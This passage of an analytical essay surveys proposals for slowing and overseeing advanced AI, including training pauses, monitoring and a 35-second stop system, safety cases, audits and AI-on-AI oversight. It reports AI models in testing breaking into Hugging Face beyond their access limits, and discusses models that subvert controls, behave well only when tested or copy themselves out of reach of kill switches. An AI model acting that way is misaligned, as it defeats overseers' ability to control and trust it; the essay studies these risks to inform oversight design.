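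Neither pause stopped all work. In August, OpenAI restarted research workloads one at a time as each met the new security requirements, moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Many Astra workloads were still waiting when the company announced the pause on 18 August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also waiting while staff gathered evidence from smaller ones. Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development, and that the industry preferred the term "pacing".

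People are still the slow part of the new safeguards. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish whether it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. In that hour, a system that thinks 1,000 times faster than people would do as much thinking as a person does in about 42 days.

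By November, OpenAI could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The same system would do less than ten hours of thinking in that time. This is a great improvement in the off switch, but the 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide to give the order. The automatic stop for models that reach the internet is faster because it doesn't require a human decision.

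OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computation being monitored. The pauses are evidence that a leading company can stop valuable work for a week or two without an agreement with its rivals, but they provide much less evidence about whether any company would stop for a year.

### Rivals who keep going

Axios compares the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that they all slow down, but whatever the others do, it gains by continuing. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin, and it wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until such rules exist.

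The comparison to a simple prisoner's dilemma fits only if each company expects to benefit from winning. A company that believed the race would probably kill everyone would have a reason to stop even if no other company did. Companies have also behaved less selfishly than the dilemma predicts. In August, Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had paused some training too by 2 September.

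Competition between countries is a bigger obstacle to slowing down. Amodei wants companies to slow down but considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. A country that slows down alone can use up its lead only once. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. He would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

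Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs and whether China would make a deal. A slowdown within the United States might be sufficient if the research needs only one or two years, but if it needs ten, hardly anything short of an international agreement would help.

Any agreement would also need verification. Inspectors could count chips and monitor large data centres, which makes Aguirre's caps easier to check than most alternatives. They could not easily detect a better training method, an undeclared use of a model in research, or a perplexity score withheld by a company. Outside audits might reveal some of this, but auditors would need far more access than companies usually give. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls for restraint at the United Nations in September 2026 but said that the situation demanded practical solutions.

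### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Antitrust law is a further obstacle in the United States. When competitors agree to produce less or improve their products more slowly, customers are usually worse off, so such agreements are legally suspect. After the Anthropic Institute suggested in 2026 that the world should have the option of a coordinated pause, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one.

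Antitrust regulators have reason to be suspicious of agreements between AI companies to slow down, even when the stated aim is safety. Leading companies that could agree on how fast to improve their products could also use safety as an excuse to keep prices high or exclude new competitors. There is no such agreement when a company pauses by itself or when a statutory cap requires it to hold back. The antitrust problem is therefore an argument for having governments set the limits, and a much weaker argument against limits in general.

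### The cost of waiting

Delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that superintelligence might also reduce other dangers if it came soon enough.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to save lives overall. Suppose superintelligence would prevent 10 million deaths a year, so a one-year delay would mean 10 million more deaths. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive. The delay would then save lives overall if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 800. If superintelligence would prevent 60 million deaths a year, the threshold would be about one in 130.

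These are small reductions, so a year's delay looks worthwhile to anyone who thinks the risk is substantial and the year would be used well. It looks much worse to someone like Thorstad, who doubts the arguments for extinction risk, or to someone who expects companies to waste the time. Each further year of delay also does as much harm as the first, while safety researchers may learn less from it. The calculation counts only people alive today. Including future generations would make extinction count as far worse, which would strengthen the case for delay if delay reduces the risk.

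### Limiting what a system can do and know

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that most of these proposals are wrong to focus on limiting intelligence. Luuk says a system's effect on the world depends on its intelligence, its knowledge and its control, meaning the actions its permissions, tools and physical access allow. Even a highly intelligent system achieves nothing if it has no way to act, and an unintelligent one can do enormous harm if it controls a missile. Luuk would therefore restrict systems' permissions and keep dangerous knowledge from them.

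Luuk supports this with simulations of an agent that makes progress by testing ideas. Intelligence helps it choose which idea to test but does not make the tests any faster. Write r for the share of ideas that would work. A more intelligent agent picks the best idea with probability h, a less intelligent one does so with probability l, and otherwise each picks at random. When their tests take equally long, the more intelligent agent is faster by a factor of:

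M = [h + (1 − h)r] / [l + (1 − l)r]

If h is 0.9, l is 0.1 and one idea in ten works, the more intelligent agent is about 4.8 times as fast. It can never be more than h/l times as fast, which is nine times here, however rare good ideas become.

Slow tests limited even a perfect agent, which needed 9.4 units of time to finish when tests were quick, as they might be in software, and 902 when each test took 100 times as long, as in a laboratory. Luuk then added ten steps that required authorisation. In the digital simulation, these cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The superintelligent agent wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting for permission took up a much larger share of its total time than of the ordinary agent's.

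These results partly follow from how Luuk defines intelligence. The agents can only choose between ideas that the simulation gives them, so none can invent a test that needs fewer resources or replace an experiment with a calculation. The ninefold ceiling might not apply to a system that could do either. The simulation also treats authorisation steps only as delays. Real checkpoints protect people if the person giving permission can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and an official with seven seconds for each decision could not do that, however long the requests had waited.

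Luuk accepts that the protection is weaker in purely digital work, where tests are fast, and recommends requiring physical steps there. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI's models got around the limits the company had set on what they could reach. In Luuk's terms, they used their abilities to gain more control, so it is risky to restrict control while letting intelligence grow freely.

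The great advantage of restrictions on control over a ban or a cap is that a company can impose them on its own systems immediately, without waiting for its rivals or for China. OpenAI did so when it cut frontier training off from the internet. But the restrictions also make a system less useful, so its owners will be under pressure to relax them. A hospital gets little from a diagnostic system that isn't allowed to see patients' records, and a company gets little from an agent that has to ask permission before every action.

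## Proposals to strengthen human oversight and institutions

If owners have reasons to relax the restrictions on their systems, somebody has to be able to notice and object. Some proposals would therefore make people and institutions faster, better informed or harder to bypass. Many of these would help with today's AI, but they may not work for a system far more capable than its overseers, because safeguards that depend on people recognising a bad decision fail when people cannot recognise one.

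### Governments that can act in time

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask what governments should aim for if superintelligence arrives this century. They assume, without arguing, that it will. Since people already disagree about what governments should do, they use a "vector field" approach instead of choosing one political philosophy. A vector field has an arrow at every point, like a wind map showing which way the wind blows. In the paper, each point is a political view, and the arrow shows how someone who holds that view should change their priorities if superintelligence were coming.

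If X is the weight someone now gives to an aim, and Y is the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring, then f_Y(X) is the weight they should give that aim in those circumstances. In the simplest case, f adds the same amount for everyone. For example, if one person gives quick government decisions a weight of 2 out of 10, another gives them 6, and the new circumstances add 3, they should move to 5 and 9. They still disagree, but both want faster government than before. The method is useful only if these changes form a pattern, because if superintelligence had a different implication for every ideology, f would be just a long list.

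Bostrom and colleagues derive twelve aims this way, including sharing new wealth and preventing the mistreatment of digital minds. The aim closest to oversight, "speed and decisiveness", is that governments should be able to decide quickly and carry out their decisions worldwide, or else slow AI down until ordinary procedures can cope. This might require changing constitutions quickly and reaching global agreements much faster than countries now negotiate treaties. Leaders should also understand the technology well enough to follow technical arguments, because otherwise they have to choose between conflicting experts without knowing why the experts disagree.

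Faster decision-making can weaken safeguards, since a constitution that a government can change in a week gives people less protection from that government. Bostrom and colleagues also want to prevent power from becoming needlessly concentrated, but they do not establish how much of that risk to accept for a given gain in speed. *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the paper for not making clear what share of the important aims its list includes, or why the list is worth having at this stage. The criticism is partly fair, because Bostrom and colleagues describe the direction in which policy should move but seldom how far.

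Governments also cannot speed up enough to match a very fast machine. If a legislature passed a law in a week instead of three months, a system running at 1,000 times human speed would still have the equivalent of 19 years to think, down from 250. Slowing AI down would work better, if governments could do it before the system was able to resist.

### A committee for the difficult cases

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, reject three assumptions behind current AI regulation:

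- AI develops continuously from narrow programs to general ones and then to superintelligence.
- Regulators can sort systems into levels, as the European Union's AI Act does with its four categories of risk.
- AI is a tool.

They think a superintelligence would be a new kind of agent, and that living with it would change how people think and feel. Risk would then develop within the relationship between people and machines, instead of coming from outside with a probability and severity that experts could estimate. They call this "spherical risk", after the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's theory of the shared spaces, from couples to nations, that shape people. Their example is a man who took his own life after becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot, and whose father then sued Google.

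Yang and colleagues' case for a complete break between superintelligence and earlier AI is mostly philosophical. Reviewers with more decisions than they can check fall behind even if the machine is an ordinary tool. But Yang and colleagues do identify a real weakness in risk estimates that treat the overseer's judgement as fixed, because someone who has come to depend on a system may be less able to see its faults.

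Their practical proposal has four steps.

1. A monitoring program compares how well the current model and a reference model predict incoming data. If the current model's shortfall adds up to more than a limit set by people, the program treats the situation as morally unfamiliar and interrupts the system.
2. A second program looks for conflicting instructions, such as a duty to break down a door to rescue someone and a ban on damaging property. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. The program uses a four-valued logic, in which a statement can be true, false, both or neither, so it can mark the conflict as "both" and set it aside.
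3. A small language model explains the conflict in plain words.
4. A committee of philosophers, lawyers and AI scientists, with some public participation, makes a ruling, which becomes a new rule for the system.

The committee could easily have too much to do. If a system made a million decisions a day and suspended one in 10,000, the committee would receive 100 cases a day. At half an hour each, these would take 50 hours to review. Yang and colleagues aim to detect more than 90% of conflicts. If those 100 cases were 90% of all conflicts, another 11 a day would go through unnoticed. The committee could save time with rulings that settle many similar cases at once. But some cases cannot wait, and the person behind the locked door might die while the committee deliberated.

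The proposal would be even less reliable with a superintelligence. The monitor looks for situations that the model predicts badly, but a superintelligence might predict a situation very well and still do something terrible in it. The superintelligence would also have to accept the committee's rulings. Yang and colleagues would give the machine and each person an equal vote on changes to the rules, because a machine much stronger than people would have no reason to obey their commands. That reason doesn't explain why the machine would settle for one vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that digital voters could also copy themselves until they outnumbered everyone else. Yang and colleagues concede that people might sign a contract with a superintelligence and discover that "every line of the contract remains open to reinterpretation".

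### Finding out whether oversight is keeping up

A company cannot sensibly decide how much more oversight to add without knowing how much it has. Chan and colleagues explain why this is hard to guess when AI research is automated. Automation gives researchers more time, which they could spend on checking or on building more capable systems that need more checking. Companies can monitor AI agents continuously, which would not be acceptable with employees. But they may also employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to notice mistakes and putting dangerous decisions in fewer hands.

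Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures for tracking oversight and recommend five of them to companies. The last column of the table is about whether each measure would still be informative if the AI were far more capable than the staff.

| What the company records | Effort required | With a far more capable system |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Among the lowest | Still informative, since staff know which decisions they hand over |
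| How researchers divide their time | Among the lowest | Still informative, though an hour of review may achieve less |
| What AI systems have permission to do | Among the lowest | Informative only if the system cannot exceed its permissions |
| Incidents in which AI subverts controls | Somewhat more | Includes only the incidents that somebody detects |
| How well past oversight worked | The most | Fails where nobody can recognise the errors |

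The easiest measures would be the most reliable, because they record what people did and allowed and do not require anyone to judge the AI's work. For the same reason, they reveal less. A company might find that its researchers spend ten hours a week on review without learning how many errors they miss. A fall in recorded incidents could mean that the AI was behaving better or hiding more. Planting errors, one of the remedies for inattentive supervisors, would help to show whether the AI had improved or reviewers were missing more, but only for the kinds of error that people can invent.

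Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the figures confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect commercial secrets but could hide a single dangerous company. If four companies had five incidents each and a fifth had 80, the total would show only an average of 20 per company.

### Rules that software can apply

Courts usually decide who was responsible after the harm has happened. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The Hugging Face breach, one of the incidents behind the case, had happened four months earlier. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal rules that software can apply while an AI agent is working, much as a stock exchange can halt trading automatically.

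Existing software can establish that an agent exists and has a technical permission, such as permission to use a database, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone had the legal authority to give it that permission. Blycha and colleagues call this the "legal attribution gap". They propose registering every agent and linking it to at least one identifiable person or organisation. Machine-readable legal documents would set out what the agent may do, and software would check each act against them. The documents could also reflect the laws and court decisions in force at the time. Withdrawing an agent's legal authority would work as a kill switch.

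A register would make it easier to find someone to pay for the damage, although, as in Matthias's example of the elevator, that person might have been unable to prevent it. The checks would be most dependable for exact rules. Software can enforce a ban on payments above $10,000 however intelligent the agent is, provided the agent cannot get around the software. But the agent could make a hundred payments of $9,999 if nobody had thought to limit the total. A duty to take reasonable care would cover such tricks, but somebody or something would have to interpret it. Blycha and colleagues list drafting, and people and agents who remain outside the system, among its limits. They have not yet tested how well it works in practice.

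*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) applies a similar idea to programming. Gholinejad proposes that once agents write more code than people can read, people should approve the project's main decisions, and automatic checks should compare every change with the record of those decisions. People would keep the authority to make these decisions, even though an agent might predict the consequences better than any engineer. This is a good use of people's limited attention because there are far fewer decisions than changes, and people can state them briefly.

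The records have to be current, however. Suppose agents make r changes a day, each change relies on k recorded facts, and each fact has a chance s of being out of date. If people review a share ρ of the changes and catch a proportion d of the ones based on outdated facts, the number that escape each day is:

E = r × [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ] × (1 − ρd)

The table assumes that each change relies on five facts, that people can review 100 changes a day and catch 80% of problems, and that automatic checks catch 90%. Except for the daily limit, these are Gholinejad's illustrative values, not measurements.

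| Changes a day | Who checks them | Facts out of date | Changes based on outdated facts that escape each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | People check all of them | 5% | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | People check 100 | 5% | 208 |
| 1,000 | People check 100 | 1% | 45 |
| 1,000 | Software checks all of them | 5% | 23 |
| 1,000 | Software checks all of them | 1% | 4.9 |

If people keep checking 100 changes a day, ten times as many changes lead to 46 times as many escapes. Better records and automatic checks together bring the number of escapes almost back to its original level. Some of these changes would be harmless, since an outdated fact is not always wrong in a way that matters.

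Records go out of date. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public projects on GitHub and found that almost half had a file of instructions for coding agents. Among the files that named locations within the project, the median file had between 9.5% and 22% that could not be found, depending on the counting method. Gholinejad has not measured whether the proposed system reduces errors. In its current version, the agent carries out one of the main checks, so a deceptive agent could approve its own work.

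### What the law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system safely. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

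If nobody could understand a superintelligence's relevant limits, a strict reading of Article 14 of the EU AI Act would keep it out of high-risk work. On a looser reading, a company might comply by training someone to approve decisions she could not really judge. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" give regulators and courts some room to choose between these readings. The strict reading would protect people better, but it would also deprive them of whatever good the system could do in that work.

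These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. Yang and colleagues explain that the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready, and that the European Commission proposed tying the start date to their availability. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment has postponed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, they would grow about 22-fold in those 16 months. Regulators might use the extra time to write better standards, but those standards would apply to much more capable systems.

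The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its term for all AI, so the Accord is not specifically about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

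The companies are due to hire auditors a month before minimum standards for internal controls arrive on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may begin without an agreed standard to apply. They could still determine whether a company had followed its own rules, kept proper logs and given its safety team enough staff. They could do this without understanding everything the AI did, so auditing is more likely to remain useful as AI improves. Auditing would help with accountability, one of Rost's six tests, but an auditor who found every procedure in order could still miss a dangerous model.

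### Safety cases and stop orders

Auditors could also examine a company's safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power companies use safety cases to set out claims about a plant's safety and the evidence for each. The burden of proof is on the company, so overseers who cannot tell whether a system is safe can refuse permission without proving that it is dangerous.

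OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The documentation would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment. Starting before a model is finished makes sense, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, mainly covers released models. It covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight.

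OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because AI becomes complex in new ways at each level of capability. A superintelligence would also rule out the simplest argument for safety, which is that a system is not capable enough to do serious damage. The company would instead have to show that its controls would hold or that the system had good aims. If it relied on tests, a system that recognised it was being tested might behave well only until the tests ended.

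A company also needs a way to stop a system when its safety case turns out to be wrong. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system behind the company's 35-second stop for research jobs. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model under training and, depending on the risk, raises an alert or pauses the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests more output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay, which occurs because earlier permissions are stored temporarily.

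If Control Room breaks down, or is switched off or tampered with, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This is a strong design against a capable system, because disabling Control Room would stop the system too. But it works only on jobs that need permission, and a model that had copied itself to a computer outside OpenAI would no longer need it.

### Using AI to oversee AI

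OpenAI's monitor, Gholinejad's code-checking agent and the language model that writes to Yang and colleagues' committee are all AI systems. The main objection to such arrangements is that people still have to trust an AI system. People who cannot tell whether a powerful system is deceiving them may be no better at telling whether its monitor is. The two might also share faults if developers trained them in similar ways.

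Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any agreement, so that a person's consent would no longer show that a deal was acceptable. They suggest that such an agreement might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an "AI guardian" had approved it. But the guardian would need to understand persuasion about as well as the persuader does, so it could manipulate the person too, and the person would be no better at noticing.

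One reply is that people can rely on narrow tools whose work they can check. Control Room's permission check only determines whether a job is still allowed to run. Engineers can test it by stopping a harmless job and timing the result, and they need not trust its intentions because it has none. Drexler took the idea of specialised AI much further in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He expected AI to develop into many services that together could perform tasks at a superintelligent level, rather than into a single opaque agent that improves itself. People could test a translation service, for instance, on documents they had already translated.

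This reply is convincing for jobs that people can define exactly, such as limiting payments, blocking internet access or checking a proof. It does not help with the AI guardian, because nobody can write down everything that makes an agreement unfair. Checking each service separately may also miss what the services do together. Drexler expected some services to be broad and some to develop new services, so the collection could grow faster than people could test it.

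Competition may weaken even good oversight tools. Mowshowitz predicts in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that people will remove humans from the loop once humans no longer contribute, and will try to undo restrictions that keep AI systems as mere tools. OpenAI's monitoring uses extra computing power, which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* calls a "severe efficiency tax". A company that skipped such monitoring could do more research with the same chips. Legal duties and outside audits would therefore matter even if every oversight tool worked perfectly.

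People could also give the broader monitors less power. They would not have to trust a monitor as much if it could pause jobs but not approve them or grant them new access. A dishonest monitor could still fail to report real dangers or waste time with false alarms, but it could not lift a spending limit or open an internet connection. Narrow tools would still enforce those limits even if the monitor missed everything, but they would not protect a government from bad advice that its ministers chose to follow.
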